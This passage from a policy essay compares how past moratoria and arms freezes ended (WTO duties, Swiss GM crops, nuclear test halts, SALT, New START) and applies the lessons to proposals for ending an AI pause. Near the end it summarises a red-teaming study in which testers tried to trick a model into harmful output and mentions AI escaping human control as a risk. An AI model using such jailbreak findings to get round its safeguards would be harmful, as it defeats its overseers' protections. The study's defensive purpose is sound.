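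The agreement, which now has 67 participants, leaves out the members who were hardest to persuade. India and Pakistan object to the group's use of WTO staff and institutions without the other members' consent. The United States, which is promoting its own pact, insists that the agreement is not a WTO agreement (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026)). A partial deal is still worth having in trade, much more so than in an AI pause, because two countries that stop taxing each other's downloads both benefit whatever Brazil does.

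### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland

On 27 November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Supporters argued that scientists needed time to study the crops' effects, and the government set up a national research programme the following month. The ban never covered field trials or the sale of modified crops as food or animal feed, as SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* explains. (SECB is the Swiss government's expert committee on biosafety.)

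In July 2009, more than a year before the ban was due to end, the government asked Parliament to extend it by three years. The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) gives two main reasons. The research programme would not report until the middle of 2012, and Switzerland still had no rules for growing modified and ordinary crops in the same country without mixing them ("coexistence"). Such rules would have to protect seed production and vulnerable wild plants, and let consumers choose what they bought. The government told two of its departments to draft them by the end of October 2013. The extended ban would end on 27 November 2013, so Parliament and the farmers would have had less than a month to deal with the draft rules even if the departments met their deadline.

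The research programme finished, and its researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no harm to health or the environment specific to genetically modified plants. According to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, the government published draft coexistence rules in 2013 that met broad opposition, and in 2016 it was still citing doubts about coexistence as the reason for another extension. It then proposed confining modified crops to special zones, but Parliament extended the ban without adopting the zones.

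By the fourth extension, plant breeders could edit a crop's genes without adding any from another species, and Parliament had to decide whether the ban should cover these plants too. It kept them under the ban while the government worked on separate rules. In 2025 a parliamentary committee proposed extending the ban to the end of 2027. The government asked for 2030 instead, and both chambers agreed, the Senate with no votes against and two abstentions (Swissinfo).

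| Ban due to end | Extended to | What the extra time was for | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | November 2013 | Finishing the research and drafting coexistence rules | Research finished in 2012; no rules adopted |
| November 2013 | End of 2017 | Settling the coexistence rules | Drafts met opposition; no rules adopted |
| End of 2017 | End of 2021 | Coexistence rules and special growing zones | Parliament did not adopt the zones |
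| End of 2021 | End of 2025 | Deciding how to treat gene-edited plants | Government drafted a separate law |
| End of 2025 | End of 2030 | Completing the law on newer techniques | Still a draft when Parliament voted in June 2025 |

The ban was meant to last five years and will have lasted 25 if it ends on the current date. The scientists roughly met their deadline, but their findings did not settle the matter because many of the ban's supporters also wanted to protect the reputation of Swiss farming. Similarly, if a government pauses AI development until researchers have answered certain safety questions, the research might go well without resolving the political disagreement.

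Extending the ban was also easy. Every canton supported the first extension, as did the farmers' organisations, consumer groups and environmental groups. Opposition came mostly from researchers, who could still run field trials during the ban, and from some business organisations. The government said in 2009 that neither farmers nor consumers urgently needed modified crops. Because so few people were impatient for the ban to end, nobody had much reason to do the unpopular work of writing rules that would allow the crops.

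### American taxes on internet access

The United States Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in October 1998, five months after the WTO's promise. For three years, the act barred states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out electronic commerce. It also created a 19-member commission to recommend a lasting policy on taxing online business. The commission reported in 2000, but it lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations.

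Congress twice let the ban lapse before renewing it, for about five weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003. It backdated the second renewal to cover the gap. It extended the ban to 2007, then to 2014, and then for a few months at a time through clauses in spending bills. In February 2016 it made the ban permanent.

The permanent law came more than seven months before the extension then in force was due to expire. Congress removed the end date without reaching the kind of settlement that the commission was supposed to work out, and left open the larger question of when states could make online retailers collect sales tax. For years some senators had tried to tie the two issues together, hoping that colleagues who wanted to renew the popular ban would accept sales tax legislation along with it. This was much the same tactic as Brazil's, and it worked no better. The Supreme Court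 settled the sales tax question in 2018.

States and cities lost revenue under the ban, but they had no vote in Congress, so they could not block an extension. Companies would be in a similar position under a national law pausing AI, since a majority of legislators could extend the pause without their consent.

### Successor, extension or lapse

| Moratorium | What happened at its end dates | Position now | Successor rules |
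|---|---|---|---|
| WTO ban on duties | Repeated extensions, two temporary lapses, then the 2026 lapse | Lapsed | Agreement among 67 members, not yet in force |
| WTO ban on certain intellectual property complaints | Repeated extensions, then a lapse in 2026 | Lapsed | None |
| Swiss ban on growing modified crops | Five extensions | In force to the end of 2030 | None on coexistence |
| US ban on taxing internet access | Repeated extensions and two temporary lapses | Permanent since 2016 | The ban itself, without an end date |

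None of these end dates clearly led to the lasting rules that the moratorium was supposed to give people time to write. The electronic commerce agreement comes closest, but most of the work on it was done before the final deadline, and it binds only those who wanted it. The end dates did make governments decide something, usually to extend the moratorium. This is probably because agreeing on a new date is easier than resolving the dispute that led to the moratorium, which lasting rules would require.

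The two moratoria that have lapsed were the WTO's, which needed every member's consent to be extended. A majority could extend the Swiss and American bans over the minority's objections. An AI treaty that required unanimous consent for an extension would resemble the WTO's moratoria in this respect, while a national law would be closer to the Swiss ban. The comparison is suggestive at best, because there are only four cases and two of them lapsed at the same conference.

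Demand for the banned activity was also unusually weak. No government was ready to tax downloads on 31 March 2026, and few Swiss farmers were waiting to plant modified maize. AI companies eager to resume training would fight an extension much harder than anyone fought these extensions. But governments that feared the technology would also have more to lose from a lapse, which would give them a stronger reason to compromise. We can't tell from these cases which pressure would be greater.

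These cases are not a representative sample of moratoria either. They are well known partly because they went on for so long. Moratoria that gave way to permanent rules after two years, or lapsed without objection, attract much less attention. The American and WTO bans on taxing the internet also began in the same year, with support from many of the same companies, so they are hardly independent. The seabed mining rule would not add another case, because it set a deadline for writing rules but banned nothing.

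Local moratoria on data centres might eventually make a better sample. Many American towns and counties have stopped approving new data centres, often for six months or a year, while they write rules on noise, water and electricity. No reliable count seems to exist of how many of these halts ended in new rules, an extension or a lapse. New rules may well be more common here, because the council that imposes the halt usually writes the rules too and needs no other government's agreement. Some councils can also delay only for a limited time. In California, an emergency halt on a type of development expires after 45 days unless four fifths of the council vote to extend it, and it cannot last more than two years in total. Ten days before it expires, the council has to publish a report on what it has done about the problem.

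## What happened when arms freezes reached their end dates?

Arms freezes are a closer match for an AI pause than bans on taxing downloads or planting modified crops, because they restrict things that governments badly want or fear their rivals will get first. Of five well-known freezes since 1958, two led to a new agreement at about the time they were due to end. The other three expired without one, although the governments kept observing the limits for a while in each case.

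### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union stopped too. The halt would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. Each country announced its halt separately, without a treaty or inspectors, and Eisenhower said he would renew the American one a year at a time if the talks made progress. Both superpowers hurried to test before the halt began. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks to 30 October, and the Soviet Union set off two more bombs in early November before stopping.

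A year later the negotiators had agreed on parts of a treaty but not on how to inspect suspicious tremors. Eisenhower extended the halt to the end of 1959, then announced that the United States would be free to test from 1 January but would give notice first. Although nothing replaced the expired halt, none of the three countries tested for another 20 months. The talks continued without a deadline, and the two sides stayed far apart. At one stage the Americans and British wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government offered three.

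On 10 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume nuclear testing in the autumn. The bomb designer Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would help the Americans more, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The government announced its decision at the end of August and held the first test on 1 September. It set off more than 50 nuclear explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States replied with a small underground test on 15 September but did not begin a series of atmospheric tests until April 1962, partly because President Kennedy hesitated and partly because the United States was less ready than the Soviet Union.

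Nobody can assemble a test series of that size in a few weeks, so the Soviet preparations must have begun well before the announcement, and perhaps before the July meeting. American weapons laboratories also kept designing bombs during the moratorium, and Los Alamos ran a few dozen secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields, but the Soviet Union stayed much readier to test on a large scale. In March 1962, Kennedy cited the secret Soviet preparations as a reason never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. When the Senate considered a partial test ban in 1963, the American military chiefs made their support depend on staying ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, and this readiness became open policy.

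Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist, describes the same weakness in RSIS's *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024). Other countries would notice a nuclear test, but they might not notice a government secretly building up its ability to test while planning to revoke its moratorium.

By 1961 the testing halt had no end date, so an end date did not cause its collapse. Either side could leave at a few days' notice, and Khrushchev chose a moment that suited him. Berlin and the American lead in missiles contributed to his decision. France had also begun testing in 1960, which let the Soviet government complain that a member of the Western alliance was gaining from the halt. Senior negotiators had no deadline for the partial ban of August 1963, and they finished it less than two weeks after meeting in Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened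 both governments, and they avoided the quarrel over inspections by leaving underground tests legal.

### A five-year freeze on missile launchers

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles and capped the number of launchers on submarines. Under Article VIII, it was due to end on 3 October 1977, five years after it took effect, unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner.

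The American negotiators tried to make that date matter by linking it to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a lasting limit on missile defences that the two countries had signed the same day. They declared that failing to reach a fuller agreement within five years could endanger their country's supreme interests. If it did, the United States would have grounds for leaving the treaty.

The freeze limited launchers but not warheads. The United States was already fitting several warheads to each missile, and the Soviet Union began deploying multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s. Together they added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement, much as AI developers could improve their algorithms under a compute cap.

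President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a successor treaty in 1974, but in March 1977 President Carter proposed deeper cuts and Brezhnev rejected them. By September the two governments had narrowed their differences but still had no text. In the last days before the agreement expired, each announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with it as long as the other showed similar restraint. By issuing separate statements, they avoided a formal extension, which Congress would have had to approve. The United States did not carry out its threat to leave the other treaty.

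Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, 20 months after the interim freeze expired. The Senate never voted on it, because Carter asked for a delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The two governments largely kept to its numerical limits anyway, and dismantled older submarines to make room for new ones. Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, promised in 1982 not to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The United States first exceeded a SALT II limit in November 1986, nine years after the freeze expired, by arming one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed.

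No treaty in force limited American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range missiles between October 1977 and December 1994, when START took effect. For much of that time, the two countries observed limits that rested on conditional promises. This history complicates the common claim, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, that February 2026 is the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped American and Russian strategic weapons.

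Those promises were fairly easy to keep. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and building many more would have taken years, so neither had to worry much about suddenly falling far behind. By contrast, in 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing only two days after announcing that it would.

### The American law that set a date for the last test

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1991 and France in April 1992. In October 1992 the US Congress passed a law that halted American tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15, mainly for safety, before the end of September 1996. After that date the law banned tests unless another country tested. It also required the president to plan for a worldwide treaty by the same date. Britain also had to stop, because it tested in Nevada.

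This law had the opposite default from a sunset clause, because it ended the remaining freedom to test on a set date, with or without a treaty. Anyone in Washington who wanted to keep testing gained nothing by stalling the talks, and those who worried about rival countries had a reason to want a treaty that would bind those countries too. The law's exception weakened these incentives somewhat, because a foreign test after the deadline would have lifted the ban.

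President Clinton never used the 15 tests. He renewed the halt several times, and formal negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994. When the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended that treaty in 1995, they set 1996 as the target for concluding the talks. China had not joined the halt and tested throughout the negotiations. France resumed testing in September 1995, carried out six tests in the Pacific and stopped for good in January 1996. China's last announced test was on 29 July 1996. Both countries wanted to finish their tests before a treaty banned them, as the superpowers had in October 1958.

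In August 1996 India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Geneva, where decisions needed a consensus. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which could act by majority vote, and the assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, six days before the American cut-off.

The treaty has never taken effect. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, including India, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). Even so, the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. Cleobury argues that such restraint grows stronger with time, because not testing has become an international norm and breaking it would now do a government more political damage. The norm may be under strain.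 American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year over American allegations that China has resumed testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### The interim deal with Iran

On 24 November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on a six-month freeze of the most worrying parts of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, got rid of its stock of gas enriched to 20 percent, installed no more centrifuges and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. In return it received a few billion dollars of its frozen oil money and some relief from sanctions. The two sides could renew the freeze by mutual consent, and they aimed to finish a full agreement within a year.

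The six months began on 20 January 2014. In July the negotiators extended the freeze to 24 November, and on that day they extended it again, to 30 June 2015. They announced the outline of a deal on 2 April, two days after their own target, and then extended the June deadline a few days at a time until they finished on 14 July.

The negotiators also missed a deadline set by Congress. A law passed in May gave legislators 30 days to review the agreement if they received it by 9 July, and 60 days if it came later that summer. The negotiators chose to delay even though the longer review gave American opponents more time to organise.

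International inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the freeze during the talks. Iran still enriched uranium to low levels and worked on better centrifuges, which the interim deal permitted within limits. The six powers kept the main oil and banking sanctions in place, so each extension cost Iran far more in lost trade than it received in released funds. The price of oil also roughly halved in the second half of 2014. The Americans also worried about delay, because other countries might tire of enforcing sanctions and many in Congress wanted to add new ones, which could have wrecked the talks.

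Iran and the United States therefore both had reasons to prefer a full agreement to another extension, and an extension to a collapse, which explains why they kept postponing the deadline and still reached a deal. The election of a more conciliatory Iranian president, Hassan Rouhani, in June 2013 also helped, as did secret meetings between American and Iranian officials in Oman, which had begun before the interim deal. President Trump took the United States out of the full agreement in 2018.

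### New START's two end dates

New START itself took effect 14 months after its predecessor, START, expired in December 2009. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it four months into that gap. Lewis (2026) recalls in *The 700 Club* that the White House proposed a short political pledge to stay within START's limits during the gap. Russia refused, partly because foreign inspectors could enter the country only under a ratified treaty.

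New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It ran for ten years from 5 February 2011, with an option to extend it for up to five more. In the last months of 2020, the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia rejected those conditions. President Biden took office 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. The two governments agreed on a full five-year extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records.

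No such option remained in 2026, and by then the treaty had lost much of its value. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, which ended inspections and data exchanges. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* says that Russia promised at the time to respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired, and that the United States did the same. For its last three years, the treaty rested in practice on something close to the parallel promises of 1977.

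In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. His deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, later said that Russia was open to a longer period, according to TASS's *Russia ready to extend New START limits beyond one year* (2025). Trump called Putin's offer a good idea but sent no formal reply. In January he told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires." The Arms Control Association, in *Trump on New START* (2026), took this as a sign that he would let the treaty lapse. Al-Monitor (2026) quoted Ryabkov as saying "The lack of an answer is also an answer" two days before the deadline.

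In New START's final hours, American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, though only the Russian side confirmed it (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The two sides agreed to restore a high-level link between their armed forces, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. The treaty expired that day, 5 February, with no successor.

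The American government gave several reasons for letting the treaty expire. Trump called it badly negotiated and said Russia was grossly violating it, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023, according to NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank. Another official complained that it left out Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons. The administration also wanted to include China, which the treaty had never covered and whose arsenal was growing fast, but China refused to join. When the treaty expired, the United States lost limits on Russia that it could no longer check through inspections, and became freer to respond to China.

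Nothing has replaced the treaty. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Washington had declined to hold talks in the current conditions. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but proposed no steps towards limits. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five long-standing nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

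### Have the two countries kept to the limits since February?

New START's limits have probably held since the treaty expired, at least on launchers. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. He said he had reason to believe that the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. Washington has made no matching promise. Lewis writes that it never formally answered Putin's offer, but Kristensen and colleagues cite an American official who rejected it after the expiry. A Russian ambassador, Belousov (2026), also told a UN conference in May that the United States and its allies had turned the offer down.

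The public launcher counts are old or approximate. The last data the two countries exchanged, from September 2022, listed 540 deployed launchers for Russia and 659 for the United States, both below the limit of 700. Lewis still relied on these figures in November 2026 when he described both countries as under the limit. Satellites can photograph silos, submarines and bombers, so a large increase in launchers would be hard to hide.

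Warheads are much harder to count. Russia declared 1,549 in 2022, one below the limit. The US State Department judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit for parts of 2024, without any large-scale breach. Kristensen and colleagues wrote in May that Russia appears to remain below the limits, but their estimate puts about 1,596 warheads on Russian missiles, 46 more than the treaty allowed, before counting any bombers. That gap is well within the uncertainty of such estimates, so it doesn't prove a breach, but outsiders can't confirm compliance either. The United States was further below the limit. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that it had about 1,370 warheads on missiles in February, and the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

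Ten months of restraint is also limited evidence that the two countries chose to hold back, because some ways to expand an arsenal take longer than that. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, but that adding 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months and reloading empty missile silos would take several years. Russia faces similar delays with its land-based missiles. Both countries had also planned their new weapons on the assumption that the limits would last.

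Some preparations were public before the treaty ended. To comply with it, the United States had disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines. In July 2025, Congress provided $62 million to start reopening them after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty expired. The 2022 figures correspond to about 11 loaded submarines, so reopening and filling four tubes on each would add 44 launchers and bring the American total to 703, just above the old limit. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take months or years and to meet resistance inside the government.

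Russia's offer covered only one year, so the voluntary limits also have an end date, in February. Putin has said that he will consider in 2027 whether to continue them.

### The date or the cost of a lapse

| Freeze | End dates | Successor by then? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt of 1958 | October and December 1959 | No | 20 months of restraint, then Soviet tests |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | October 1977 | No | SALT II signed in 1979, never ratified; restraint until 1986 |
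| American law on testing | September 1996 | Yes, six days early | Treaty never in force; no American tests |
| Interim deal with Iran | July and November 2014, June 2015 | Two weeks after the last date | United States withdrew in 2018 |
| New START | February 2021 and February 2026 | No | Extended once, then lapsed; limits apparently kept so far |

The test ban is the best evidence that an end date can bring about a successor agreement. Governments had discussed a comprehensive ban since the 1950s, and negotiators finished within days of a deadline Congress had set four years earlier. When India blocked them, the approaching date gave Australia and its supporters a reason to bypass India immediately. Delay might also have prevented a treaty, since India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

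The leading nuclear powers might plausibly have agreed on a ban in the 1990s even without the deadline, because the Cold War had ended and they had tested enough to rely increasingly on computer simulation. The deadline may still explain why the ban came in 1996.

In the Iranian case, what both sides stood to lose if the talks collapsed mattered more than the deadline. If the date had been decisive, the talks should have succeeded or collapsed in July 2014. Instead, the negotiators moved it whenever they needed to, and the potential losses stayed large throughout. The dates still helped to organise the work. After two extensions of about four and seven months, the final delays lasted only days, which suggests that the parties saw a deal within reach and little to gain from another long extension.

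New START allows a rough comparison because the United States and Russia faced the expiry of the same limits in both 2021 and 2026. They extended the treaty in 2021, and it lapsed in 2026. The main difference was how the American president viewed a lapse. Biden thought it dangerous, while Trump was willing to risk it for a better agreement. The treaty also had an extension clause in 2021 and none in 2026, but this mattered less because Putin's offer was an informal substitute, and accepting it would have required little of the United States. By 2026 inspections had stopped and China's arsenal had grown, so even a president who liked the treaty would have had less to save.

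Russia was the one asking for more time, even though it may have had the immediate advantage in a race. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead in adding warheads if the United States began to expand. Russia may have feared a long race against a richer country, or wanted to look responsible without giving up much. A government's readiness to race is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it wants a freeze to end.

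In the freezes that outlived their end dates, each government made its restraint depend on the other's, and none was in a hurry to do what the freeze had forbidden. Restraint lasted longest under SALT, where a breach would have been slow and visible, and broke down fastest over nuclear tests, which a country could prepare in secret. A lapsed limit on AI training would resemble the test halt more closely if companies had already built the data centres they needed. Their incentive to build in advance depends on who expects to gain from a lapse.

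Lewis proposes that the three largest nuclear powers use conditional restraint again, with each pledging to stay at or below 700 launchers as long as the others do. By his count, all three are already under that number, so none would need to make cuts, and satellites could verify this. He presents the proposal as a way to allow time for talks. Conditional restraint in 1977 allowed enough time to sign a treaty, but not to ratify it.

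### What five cases can prove

The number of successes depends on what counts as one. Two of the five freezes had a successor by about their final end date, namely the test ban and the deal with Iran. Allowing 20 months' grace would add a third, SALT II. Requiring the successor to take effect would leave only the deal with Iran, which the United States abandoned within three years.

If two of the five freezes count as successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. That range assumes the five were drawn at random from a long list, but historians remember these freezes because great powers took part and the results were dramatic. The United States and Russia (or the Soviet Union) were also involved in the talks in all five cases, and they learned from one to the next, as Kennedy's refusal to trust another uninspected moratorium shows.

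Including more one-sided halts would make freezes look less likely to lead to agreements, but this would have little to do with end dates, since the countries that had not stopped lost nothing when talks failed. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, at first until the end of the year, and extended the halt several times while urging the United States to join. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Cleobury adds that four nuclear powers have long had moratoria on producing material for bombs, without persuading China or Pakistan to negotiate a treaty.

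## How would current proposals end an AI pause?

No government has paused frontier AI development, so there are only proposals to compare. Most describe the restrictions in far more detail than how they would end. Finke reports that some people see the lack of agreement about how a pause would end as an obstacle to getting one. Some proposals would end the pause after a set time, and others when a condition is met, such as a scientific consensus that more powerful systems would be safe. One plan would leave the decision to a judgement about how talks with China were going.

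### Six months and twenty years

The best-known call for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories were supposed to use that time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. If they did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading company announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

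The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, which set a minimum but no expiry date. A company could have read this as permission to resume in September 2023, and a supporter as the start of a longer pause.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and he compares doing it on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks this research would be worthwhile on today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the best length for a pause depends on how quickly researchers learn during it, which nobody can know when choosing the end date.

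*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, covers a much longer period. Its first set of measures is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while governments create lasting international institutions. The 20 years are more a target for how long the measures should hold than a sunset clause. Even if a treaty were set to expire after 20 years, the deadline would put hardly any pressure on negotiators for the first decade or more.

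### Conditions in place of a date

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met. Because it also requires public support, reassuring research might not be enough to end the ban, just as it was not enough to end Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops.

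Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. Finke lists three of their conditions: an established consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, so both would presumably have to accept that the conditions had been met.

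*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under Article XV, the treaty would last indefinitely. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording borrowed from Cold War arms treaties.

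A government that leaves one of those arms treaties is free to build weapons again, but one that left the draft treaty would lose the means to build advanced AI. During the notice period, it would have to give up or permanently disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, under the supervision of an international agency. Other members could still take "protective actions" against the country after it left, including cyber sabotage and military strikes on its AI hardware, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms would discourage governments from leaving, but they might also discourage them from signing.

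Loosening the restrictions would be much easier than ending the treaty. Every member would have to accept an amendment to the main text, but a simple majority of a 15-member executive council could raise the limit on training runs far enough to end the halt in practice, and neither the United States nor China would have a veto. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but the restrictions would continue even if the conference agreed on nothing.

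A treaty with no end date may still not last. The draft's notes mention the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. That treaty was of unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

### How hard it is to write a condition

A condition for ending a pause has to be precise enough for rival governments to agree on whether it has been met. Finke considers several candidates. One is mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, which many AI developers regard as unachievable. Another is a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers, but researchers have no agreed way to test for this.

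A more practical condition might be a capable system that nobody can trick into producing harmful material. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to do this. They often succeeded on individual test cases, but none succeeded on all ten. When the challenge was opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition, governments would have lifted the restrictions just before learning the safeguards were inadequate.

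People would also try to influence whether the conditions for ending a pause were met. Companies would have strong commercial reasons to satisfy the wording of a condition, whether or not they had reduced the danger. If the condition were a period without serious AI incidents, somebody who wanted the pause to continue could cause one. If the condition were the creation of a global AI project that had to include a particular country, that country could prolong the pause by refusing to join.

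Governments could leave such questions to a council of experts. But governments might be more or less cautious than the experts, or care more about unemployment than about losing control of AI. They would also be giving up some of their power to decide, which Finke expects would make them less willing to sign.

### Five years, then perhaps two more

Finke compares seven ways of ending or relaxing an agreement. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a compute cap similar to the one Scher and colleagues propose, and that some less capable AI developers remain outside it. The signatories would have no technical means of shutting down one another's training runs, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

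There are four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well the ending tracks whether the risks have been dealt with. *Verifiability* is how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom governments keep, including a plausible way out. *Precedent* is how well similar provisions have worked in earlier agreements.

| How the restrictions end or relax | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
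|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Launch of a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| A period without serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal by one country in an emergency | Low | Low | High | Medium |
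| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A fixed time limit is the only option with two high ratings, for verifiability, because anyone can check the date, and for precedent, because many treaties have had end dates. But it rates low on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that feared it less would presumably give more weight to sovereignty and verifiability.

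The accuracy rating is low largely because developers who expected the restrictions to lapse could prepare in advance. Governments might have to broaden the restrictions to cover those preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. A known end date would also let companies and campaigners organise their lobbying over renewal around it.

The high rating for precedent seems generous. Fixed terms are common, but the WTO's moratoria and the nuclear freezes often reached their end dates without a lasting replacement. The weakness of safety-based conditions is that hardly anyone has tried them. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose.

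An agreement with no provision for ending it would still have this problem. Under international treaty law, such an agreement normally ends only if all its parties consent. But a government can sometimes leave by citing a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely example is a non-member country gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

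Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new international organisation, set up during that time, would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could end the agreement or extend it by two years. Finke does not propose a further extension.

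The five-year deadline would therefore apply to agreeing on a safety test, and passing it could take longer. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members did not yet know enough to commit to particular cuts and promised to do research instead. Finke, however, would impose restrictions from the start because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

Agreeing on a test may be easier than making AI safe, but it could take longer than five years. The Swiss government, for example, has spent more than 15 years trying to settle the rules for growing genetically modified crops. Finke's plan also requires every party to accept the conditions, although a variation would let a named group of parties decide. Without that variation, a government that wanted the agreement to lapse could reject both the conditions and the extension.

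Governments could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose this period by imagining that an outsider had obtained enough chips to catch up and was starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have that long to respond. In a sample of 86 international agreements, 28 percent had notice periods of roughly four months or less. This clause makes a five-year term less firm, because a government could claim that almost any surprising advance in AI was extraordinary. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

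### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

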